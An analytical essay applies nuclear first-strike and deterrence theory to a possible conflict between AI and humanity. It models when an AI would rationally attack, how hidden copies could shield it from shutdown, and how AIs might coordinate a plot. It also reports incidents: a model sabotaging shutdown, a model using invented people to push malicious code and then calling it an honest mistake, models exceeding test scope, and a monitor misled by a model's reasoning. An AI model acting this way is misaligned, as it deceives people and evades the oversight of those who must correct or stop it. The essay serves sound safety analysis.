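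Two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists the fact that loss leaves out this stage as one of the points to consider before developers base limits on it.

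Other measures also have problems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady rise in the time horizon can therefore hide large changes in the rate of improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

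None of these figures measures power in a conflict. The bargaining calculation depends on how many percentage points humans' chance of winning falls each year, and nobody knows how to derive that from a model's loss or test scores. The chance of winning also depends on which computers and machines the AI can control, how closely people watch it, and how well they can defend themselves. Humans may use other AI systems to defend themselves, so an advance that strengthens a potential attacker may strengthen the defenders too. A sevenfold acceleration in loss could change the odds a lot or hardly at all. Even a small change could make war more likely if either side took the acceleration as proof that its own position was about to collapse.

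## Whether either side could strike back

A side that thinks its position is about to collapse still has a reason not to strike first if the other side could do serious damage in return. Once both superpowers had missile submarines, each could assume that the other would be able to retaliate. Whether the same holds for AI and humanity depends on what humans could still do to an AI that had attacked them, and what an AI could still do to humans who had tried to shut it down.

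### How much damage would be enough

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. An attempt costs I and disarms the victim with probability π. If it works, the attacker gains V. If it fails, the victim retaliates and the attacker loses D. Waiting is worth 0, so attacking is better only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, which means

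V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by making an attempt and another 100 if it fails and the other side retaliates. An attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize worth about 12 units to break even, while one with a 50% chance needs a prize worth 102.

Tan analyzes rival states racing to build AGI and uses the nuclear formula only as a contrast. In that race, Tan sees no credible second strike. A misaligned AGI would ruin both the state that built it and its rival, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect each state's choice between leading and following. That argument doesn't apply to the AI, which might fare well in the disaster. The nuclear formula fits an AI better, if humans could punish it for a failed attack.

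The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. An AI that expects humans to shut it down loses something by waiting, and this loss must be subtracted from the numerator. The last column below includes this subtraction, which Tan does not make.

| Chance of success | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 20 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 and waiting costs 10 |
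|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 1.2 | None |
| 90% | 12 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 22 | 82 |
| 10% | 910 | 190 | 810 |

The threat of retaliation strongly deters an attack when success is doubtful. But an AI that is nearly sure of winning, and expects waiting to leave it worse off, would attack even if winning brought no prize.

### What humans could do after an attack

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what humans could do in the worst case, where an AI has spread around the world, threatens a catastrophe, and can keep running without human maintainers. It covers three responses that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

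One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power grids. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts it tenfold. Nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. The pulse would also cripple the power and communications that people need to survive and keep fighting, and other nuclear states might mistake the launch for an attack on them and retaliate. An AI with shielded robots or backups might recover sooner than humans. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable and would keep it as a last resort.

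Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. It would also disrupt finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- The large networks that carry most long-distance traffic could stop announcing their routes. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably in other countries.
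- Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the rest are in allied countries, so this is the more practical target. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- People could physically disconnect the internet's exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 cables, counting planned ones, as well as satellites and private networks. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in the time available.

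Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Humans would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. The obvious danger is creating a second AI that humans cannot control, but restrictions strong enough to prevent that might leave a hunter too weak to win. On the other hand, the hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to search for computing power.

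Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat such an AI, so prevention is essential. But to deter an attack, humans only have to be able to do enough damage to make attacking a poor choice. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. An AI confined to a few known buildings would be far more exposed than the one he describes.

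The harm that retaliation would do to humans is a bigger problem for deterrence. An AI might doubt that people would wreck their own power grid to punish it, especially if it had taken control but left them alive and well fed. The threat is most believable if the AI's attack would leave humans with nothing to lose.

### What an AI would lose without people

Present-day AI also depends on people to supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that its chips need. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, the data centres would eventually stop, even if no one had retaliated.

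In Tan's terms, this dependence reduces the prize, whereas retaliation makes failure worse. Dependence can therefore deter even an AI that is certain to win. Suppose victory is worth 20 to an AI if people keep its machines running and 2 if they don't. With a 90% chance of success, the AI needs a prize of 12, so it would attack only if its victory left the workers alive and willing, or at least able, to work. So dependence protects people from extermination much better than from conquest.

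An AI's dependence on human workers is also one of the two sources of leverage in Mohseni's model, and automation reduces it. An AI could attack before automating everything, as long as its existing equipment would last until machines could make replacements. Suppose its chips would last five years without human help. Killing its workers would be fatal if it needed eight years to build an automated chip industry, but it could survive if robots already did much of the work and it needed only four. A large stock of spare chips would also give it more time. Humans who watched only for full automation would therefore overestimate how long their protection would last.

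### Whether nuclear weapons would deter an AI

A nuclear power deters its rival by threatening the rival's population. An AI has no population or cities, but it may value data centres, power stations and chip factories, all of which nuclear weapons can destroy. These are also the AI's means of fighting, so attacking them would both punish and disarm it.

Direct strikes on power and computing sites would be a serious threat to an AI in a few known places but a weak one to an AI spread around the world. Vermeer did not study such strikes because he thought they would be hard to extend to the whole globe. Many of these sites are also close to people.

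The threat also works only if the weapons survive the AI's attack. Writers on rivalry between states disagree about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers risks from AI, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that it probably could not. The attacker would have to disable everything at once, since a single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can respond cheaply with decoys, netting over roads and faster missile trucks. Destroying the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister in case the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Above all, nobody can rehearse such an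 attack on the real target.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise expects that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable an arsenal, and thinks an attempt might leave dozens of warheads usable. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They point out that nuclear weapons rely on old, simple technology and are not connected to any network an AI could hack, but add that the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

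Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale claims that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A defender who spends $10 million on an interceptor to stop a $1 million missile will run out of money before the attacker does, but could afford to win if the interceptor cost $100,000. A country with a large lead in AI could then build enough satellites to track its rival's weapons and enough interceptors to stop any that survived a first strike. The rival could build more missiles, but each would cost more to build than to stop.

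The tenfold saving is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale cites two rocket companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects these to get cheaper too, because much of the price of a specialised component covers its design and testing.

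Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that there could be dangerous periods if AI improved faster than defenders could adapt. A country would notice if its rival launched thousands of new satellites, but it might not notice if the rival's AI became much better at analysing existing data.

A rogue AI would face the same technical obstacles. It would need to be almost certain of disabling every weapon, with no chance to practise. The attacker Pimpale describes also builds its satellites and interceptors over years, which a rogue AI could hardly do unless it controlled a state or worked for one. But public opinion and the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons, which help restrain states, might not restrain an AI. A trusted AI might have a different advantage, because it could already be working inside the systems it wanted to disable.

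An AI might not need to disarm humans before attacking, because nuclear retaliation requires a known culprit and a target, and humans might have neither after a cyberattack or an epidemic of unknown origin. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a desperate state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile, which would not require a target. This might deter another state, but an AI that no longer needed people would have much less to fear from failed harvests. Nuclear weapons are therefore most useful against an AI that is already vulnerable for other reasons.

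### What an AI could do after a shutdown

An AI that exists only on its developer's computers can do nothing after the developer switches it off. Copies elsewhere could preserve its ability to strike back, as missile submarines do for a nuclear power, because an attacker would have to find all of them. If humans had a 90% chance of finding each copy, and each search were independent, they would have a 35% chance of finding all of ten copies and a 0.5% chance of finding all of fifty. Their chances would be much better if the copies shared a weakness, such as a recognisable pattern of network traffic.

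This possibility has come closer during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new hardware. By October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report on experiments at Anthropic, estimated that small models might be only months away from spreading across cheap household devices. The copies might take days to double in number, but no one could switch them all off from a central point. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company advises people to make their systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which such copies are "here to stay".

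Larger models are harder to hide. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that copying one means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which would probably look suspicious on a monitored network. Leading models already run in several data centres, as Vox notes, but their developers know about those copies and can normally switch them off.

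A surviving copy may not be able to retaliate. Wohlstetter required a retaliatory force to receive its orders, reach the enemy and get through the defences, and a small model on a television box might do none of this. Tan's formula shows how much this matters to humans considering a shutdown. Suppose they have a 35% chance of finding every copy, and the attempt itself causes a loss of 1. If the surviving copies could do damage of 100, a successful shutdown would have to be worth about 189 to justify the risk. If they could do damage of only 2, a value of 7 would be enough. At present, the copies easiest to hide are also the least dangerous, though a hidden copy might later gain access to better computers.

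Hidden copies of an AI would give it less reason to fear shutdown even if they could do no harm, much as stored weights would. Developers can refuse to store the weights of an AI that rebels, but they can't delete a copy they can't find. A hidden copy would therefore also leave the AI with less to lose if its rebellion failed.

Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike reassured the superpowers because both sides had them. If an AI could survive anything humans did, but humans could not survive an AI attack, only the AI would be more secure. Humans would have more to fear, because they could no longer rely on shutting it down.

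The most dangerous moment might be when the first copies of the AI escape. A country can build submarines openly for years, and its rival may dislike this without treating it as an act of war, but an AI that copies itself out of its developers' control has already done something that shutdown is supposed to prevent. Humans would also have a strong reason to act at once, because they would know that their chances were best while there were few copies. The AI could keep the copies secret, but then they would not deter anyone. If it revealed that they existed but not where they were, as navies do with submarines, humans would start looking for them.

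Copies reassure an AI only if it cares about them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an AI's goals may refer only to itself, so that a copy's success would not matter to it. The article cites experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, on whether models would resist being switched off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that this was their only copy and that they would never run again if switched off. They may have cared about their copies, or the warning may just have made the shutdown sound more serious.

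### Building retaliation in deliberately

Humans could try to preserve their ability to strike back. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, any deterrent works only if the other side knows which action will bring a response and believes that the response will follow and cause it serious losses.

The title refers to "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a plan for deterrence between states proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for states to agree on steps of escalation and to put data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Delaney gives about a 25% chance that such sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay American AI development by at least six months.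 One difficulty is that AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious point at which a rival should act. Another is that developers could protect their computing power, which is easy to sabotage while it is concentrated in a few places, by moving it underground or spreading it out.

Part of this plan would also help against a rogue AI. People could cut off a remote data centre without blacking out a city, so a threat to cut it off would be more believable. A red line for an AI could also be clearer than one between states, because copying itself without permission is a definite act, even if it is hard to detect. But a state that protects its data centres from foreign sabotage may also protect a rogue AI inside them.

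A forum post, *non technical strategies for confronting a human level ai*, suggests using kill switches as leverage. A central switch would have the same weakness as the exposed Thor and Jupiter missiles if an AI could disable it at the start of an attack. Hand-operated breakers at many power stations and data centres would be harder to disable all at once, particularly if local staff knew when they could use them without orders. Vermeer thinks this kind of planning could allow quick local and national responses that would do less harm than one global measure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

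An off-switch threatens a peaceful AI as well as a hostile one, because humans can use it first. A mechanism that works only after humans have lost control, such as the "dead hand" that Salib and Goldstein suggest for chip production, threatens only an attacker. Another example would be a data centre that stops unless people regularly authorise it to continue, though developers could also withhold permission from an AI that had done nothing wrong. An AI with no plans to attack would have less to fear from these devices than from an off-switch, as long as it believed they would not go off by mistake.

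Goldstein and Salib expect that states afraid of losing their nuclear deterrent to AGI might turn to automatic launch systems or let more people order a launch. They warn that both would raise the risk of an accidental war. A system with a 1% chance of misfiring each year has about an 18% chance of misfiring at least once in twenty years.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much harm a misfire would do. If a false alarm would start a nuclear war as bad as the AI attack itself, the system would have to cut the yearly chance of an attack by more than one percentage point to justify a 1% chance of misfiring. If a false alarm would only stop chip production, doing a tenth as much harm, a cut of more than a tenth of a point would be enough. This favours mechanisms whose effects people can reverse, such as cutting power, even though they would deter an AI less than the threat of permanent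 destruction.

A hostile AI might also set off an automatic system on purpose, if the result would hurt humans more than itself. Requiring a person to confirm the attack, as the British letters do, would make this harder. But the AI could try to deceive that person, or make sure nobody was left to give the order.

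## Attacks that unfold over months or years

Nobody can order retaliation until someone recognises that an attack is under way. Arriving warheads leave little doubt, but an AI might gain power through many small steps, most of which would look like mistakes or ordinary business. Schelling's basic game can't describe this, because each side chooses only once and the result is obvious to both. He also worked out two variations that fit better, one with repeated turns and one with warning systems.

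### Danger that builds up

In the game of repeated turns, the two sides alternate choosing whether to attack or wait, and the game ends when one attacks or the turns run out. On every turn, there is some chance that a side attacks when it should not.

Schelling showed that the number of turns makes no difference if the total danger is fixed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one side will attack without cause at some point. That is about 2.2% per turn over ten turns, or about 0.22% per turn over a hundred. The total is 20% either way, so the other side should act as it would in a game with a single turn.

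The result changes if every turn adds a danger of its own. If the chance of an unprovoked attack is 2% each month, the chance of at least one within three years is about 52% (1 − 0.98^36). When h is 0.5, a side can tolerate a danger of up to 50%, so three years is slightly too long. Both sides can work this out in advance, so whichever has the first turn attacks at once. If they expected the game to last only 34 months, the total danger would stay just under 50% and both would wait. Halving the monthly danger to 1% would double that time to 68 months.

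Whether the danger from AI builds up like this depends on its source. If people have a single AI and don't know whether it is hostile, waiting does not make it more likely to be hostile, and quiet months are mildly reassuring. If they initially think there is a 20% chance that it is hostile, and a hostile AI would have a 10% chance of attacking in any month, a year without an attack lowers their estimate to about 7%. The quiet year is much less reassuring if a hostile AI would wait for better odds. But developers keep releasing new models, and each could be dangerous. If each has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, and a new model arrives every four months, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine models released over three years is dangerous.

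### Missed attacks and false alarms

Schelling's other variation is about warning systems, which can misidentify an enemy plane as a seagull or a seagull as an enemy plane. On a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A side that demands less evidence before it launches will miss fewer attacks, but it will also launch more often when there is no attack.

When a side thinks an attack has become more likely, it makes its system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival then faces a greater danger and does the same. Whether this spiral settles depends on how strongly the two sides react to each other. Suppose each side adds half a point to its own chance of attacking by mistake for every percentage point of extra danger it sees in the other. If a shock makes one side 2 points more dangerous, the two sides end up about 2.7 and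 1.3 points more dangerous. If each adds 0.9 of a point, the same shock leaves them about 10.5 and 9.5 points more dangerous. If each adds a full point or more, the spiral never settles.

Both sides would do better with less sensitive systems. If each has a 5% chance of attacking irrationally, adding a 10% chance of attacking on a false alarm lowers the payoff of each from 0.90 to 0.73. Schelling found that if two such sides had to have identical systems, they would do best to agree to have no warning systems at all, provided they valued peace more than a successful surprise attack. But the agreement would be hard to enforce, because even a side that can see its rival's radar stations can't see how much evidence the rival will demand in a crisis.

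People monitoring an AI face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, though usually with less at stake. A false alarm in 1958 could have started a nuclear war, while a false alarm about an AI might make a company lose a day's work. People can therefore use a much more sensitive warning system, as long as their first response is small and the AI doesn't mistake it for the start of an all-out attack.

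### Steps too small to answer

A slow attack gives the victim time to respond, which makes surprise less valuable. Suppose an AI must complete ten steps to take over and has a 90% chance of hiding each one. If the chances are independent, it has a 35% chance of hiding all ten. If humans can stop it whenever they notice a step, the chance that surprise works (Q) is at most 0.35. With h at 0.9, the danger that the AI can tolerate before striking in self-defence rises from 10% to about 69%.

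This works only if humans act on what they notice. Suppose that shutting the AI down would do them 5 units of harm, and that each step the AI takes does 1 unit. If they judge each step separately, they will never shut it down, and after ten steps they will have suffered 10 units of harm. Strategists call this approach salami tactics because the attacker takes one thin slice at a time.

Humans would do better to treat each step as evidence about whether the AI is hostile. Suppose they think there is a 2% chance that it is, and they see it do something that a hostile AI does 60% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. Their suspicion should rise to about 6%, which may not justify a shutdown. After three such actions, if each is independent evidence, it should be about 35%. But it will only get that high if someone connects all three actions. If three companies each see one and regard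 it as a glitch, each company's suspicion stays at about 6%.

### A small attack on real people

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard this kind of recognition can be. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took actions beyond the task against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

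In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 then called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

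This was not a first strike. UK AISI says the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and nothing in the published findings suggests that it wanted to disable anyone who might threaten it. The incident is more useful as a test of whether people can notice an AI acting against them when they are not looking for it.

The institute did notice, but partly by luck. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and the institute had no system for watching the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of the 28th. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, but they needed days to work out from the records what else had happened. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Someone who read the record of only one run could have missed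 this. UK AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic had already missed an attack for much longer. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. One took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search had left out the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would have needed more than 17 years, so in practice only an AI can do this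 job.

An AI reviewer may also accept another AI's excuses. In October, UK AISI published a detailed study of the July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character and gave bad reasons for thinking so. In one of the earlier incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its conduct look acceptable.

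Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulator, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, although it generally said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials. What an AI says about an action may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will take that action.

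The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how far each one went, from looking into an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in no more than 8% each. All eight often looked into outside targets, which harms nobody. This is Schelling's trade-off in practice. An alarm set at the first stage would go off for every model, even those that never attack, while one set at the last stage would go off only once the attack was under way.

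Both organisations published their findings on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines how alignment failures, such as a model not respecting its limits, contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). To make its cyber tests more secure, UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also sharing the records with METR for an independent review.

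XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped make newer Claude models attack less, while UK AISI cannot rule out that those models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. People who use tests to decide how suspicious to be cannot yet know whether the danger has fallen or become harder to see.

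The incident can't be used to estimate how often models do this in ordinary use. UK AISI studied a small number of runs with the usual filters off, and it had no clear sign of similar conduct outside tests. The incident also doesn't show that people would catch a more careful attacker. Mythos 5 argued in public with people who had already found its malicious code, whereas an AI that planned to take power over several years would have strong reason to avoid such attention.

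### Whether people would act on warnings

Some people expect incidents like this to make a successful slow attack unlikely. Weaker or less patient AIs would try first and fail, and the failures would frighten governments and companies into acting before a stronger AI could succeed. On this view, the best comparison is with nuclear weapons. The superpowers came close to war several times but never used nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons, because everyone could see what would follow. People who expect warnings to have little effect might instead compare AI to climate change, where the harm is gradual and each country would like the others to pay for preventing it.

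Suppose that each incident has a 20% chance of provoking an adequate response. If the incidents are independent, ten of them give an 89% chance of at least one such response. But people can get used to incidents. If the chance halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, ten incidents give only a 35% chance, and further ones add almost nothing.

The events of 2026 partly support both views. UK AISI and Anthropic disclosed what had happened, widened their searches and changed their procedures within weeks. The Record, which covers cybersecurity, reported that the series of incidents had rattled policymakers and raised questions about who would be liable for such conduct.

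However, UK AISI had an earlier warning. By 21 July, a week before it discovered the attack, it had reported that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests, and that one attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. No single improvement had prompted it to reconsider. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had different causes, but in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests.

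A later model from another company also behaved worse than its predecessors. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI still released the model. This is weaker evidence of an ignored warning than it may seem, because UK AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such conduct. In 89% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra also concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which may be why it attacked.

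Warnings also come mainly from AIs that are bad at hiding or in a hurry. The patient AI in Saklakov's model, which waits for better odds, would give no such warning. If developers respond to each incident by training models until the visible misconduct stops, they may remove the evidence without removing the cause.

### Losing control without a strike

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without being attacked, even slowly. Their argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities or on AIs conspiring to take power.

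Large institutions serve people because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people influence even where they have few formal rights. As AI takes over the work, institutions can do without people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because a firm that keeps people in charge will lose to one that uses faster and cheaper AI. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their place in the economy through politics.

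No single step has to be alarming. If people handed over 5% of their remaining decisions to AI each year, they would still make 95% of the original decisions after one year, but only about 21% after thirty.

Christiano (2019) describes a related process in *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure. It can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, for example, or persuade someone of a claim without helping them find out whether it is true. As AI grows more powerful, the gap between the measure and the real aim matters more and becomes harder to correct, because people rely on reports from the same kind of system. Society seems to be doing well by its own figures while people lose the ability to steer it. In the second part, some AIs learn to seek influence for its own sake, and a shock such as a war or a natural disaster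 eventually makes many automated systems fail together. This failure is sudden, but by then the AIs already have most of the influence.

One objection to both accounts is that people would still own the AIs and could still vote. AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted could warn those owners that they were losing control and help them agree on a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership and votes depend on institutions continuing to respect them, and that an owner who understands the problem may still have to keep up with competitors. This reply is stronger for a company than for a large country, which can change the rules for all its companies at once but still has to compete with other countries.

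People might also notice and change course. They already know that crime figures and exam results can mislead, and they have courts, journalists and elections to help them correct mistakes. A slow process would give them decades to do this, but how much they could correct depends on whether they keep the necessary skills and bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human influence so that people could see a decline early. A third possibility is that people would lose influence but live well, since a small share of a very large economy could make everyone richer than they are today. That outcome would be milder, but people would have no way to protect their standard of living if the institutions that provided it changed.

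A first-strike model would classify all of this as peace. The chance of attack, P, could be zero for both sides throughout, and every condition for waiting would hold. But the value of peace, which the basic game fixes at 1, changes. If its value to humans fell below that of a successful first strike, attacking would be their better choice in the model, which doesn't specify whom to attack. There might be no hostile AI to deter or reassure, only thousands of companies and governments using obedient systems for their own purposes. Every off-switch might still work, but using them would also stop the hospitals, payments and food deliveries people had come to depend on.

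## Whether AI or humanity would act as one party

First-strike theory, as in Schelling's two-player game, treats each side as a single actor that decides on an attack and carries it out. A conflict between AI and humanity would involve thousands of companies, governments and AI systems. If AIs could not plan together, or humans could not agree on what to do, their side might be unable to strike at all. But division can also make war more likely, because each side then has more opponents to fear.

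### Why AIs might act together

Salib and Goldstein follow the usual practice in models of war of treating a complex group, such as a country, as a single player. They think this may be accurate for AI, even if the first AGI runs as millions of copies, because copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are in effect one decision-maker. The first AGI may also attract the investment that would otherwise have gone into rivals, so there might never be a second. The investment argument looks weaker, because one developer's success has not so far driven out the others, and UK AISI's tests included strong models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

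Goldstein considers the objection that AIs could not threaten humanity without a government of their own. He thinks they could gradually learn to act together. They might begin with labor strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits all AIs, and make joint decisions by online poll. Later they might fund a police force to protect AIs from attack, and eventually collect taxes. Cryptocurrency would let them pool money without human help, and they could use cyberattacks to punish AIs that refused to cooperate. Very large AI corporations might also grow powerful enough to rival states.

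Goldstein adds that AIs could fight a war without having their own government. Most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war deaths, and AIs living under human governments could start one. Even if they coordinated badly, they might manage a guerrilla campaign. If the rebels won in a country with weak institutions, they might found an AI state, which could later go to war with other states.

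These routes make a long war between AI and humanity easier to imagine, but most would prepare AIs poorly for a first strike. A surprise attack needs secrecy, and AIs that refused to work or collected taxes would give humans plenty of warning. A guerrilla campaign would not disarm humans before they could respond. So AIs need much more unity for a first strike than for war in general.

### Why a plot could fall apart

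AIs with different goals may have little reason to trust one another. If an attack needs 20 such AIs, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plan to humans, there is a 64% chance that at least one reports it. With 50 AIs, the chance is 92%.

An AI that expects others to report a plot has more reason to report it first. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to each AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and humans offer an informer a reward worth 30. Suppose also that each AI in the plot has a 5% chance of reporting it. In a plot of 20, there is a 38% chance that none of the other 19 reports it, so joining is worth up to 38 and can be the better choice. In a plot of 50, that chance is only 8%, so the AI does better to report the others. The others can make the same calculation, which makes each of them more likely to report first. The reward works only if AIs trust humans to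 deliver it.

Copies of one AI could avoid much of this problem. If they all reasoned alike, probably either all of them would report the plan or none would, so adding copies would hardly raise the risk of exposure. But their similarity would also help humans, because an offer that persuaded one copy to report the plan would probably persuade others in the same position. A copy might also be unable to tell whether an invitation to join the plan came from another copy or from a human posing as one.

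Copies with the same weights can also diverge, because people give them different instructions and information, and further training can change their goals. Even identical copies would compete if each wanted only its own survival. In UK AISI's July tests, some agents used an earlier agent's accounts, but they had the same task as that agent, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether copies working for rival companies would help each other.

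### Whether a model acts for later models

A model that expects to be replaced may attack early, while it still can. If its successor will pursue the same goals, the model can instead wait and leave any attack to the successor. But developers usually replace a model because they want something different, so a misaligned model could count on its successor to share its goals only if it could influence the successor's training.

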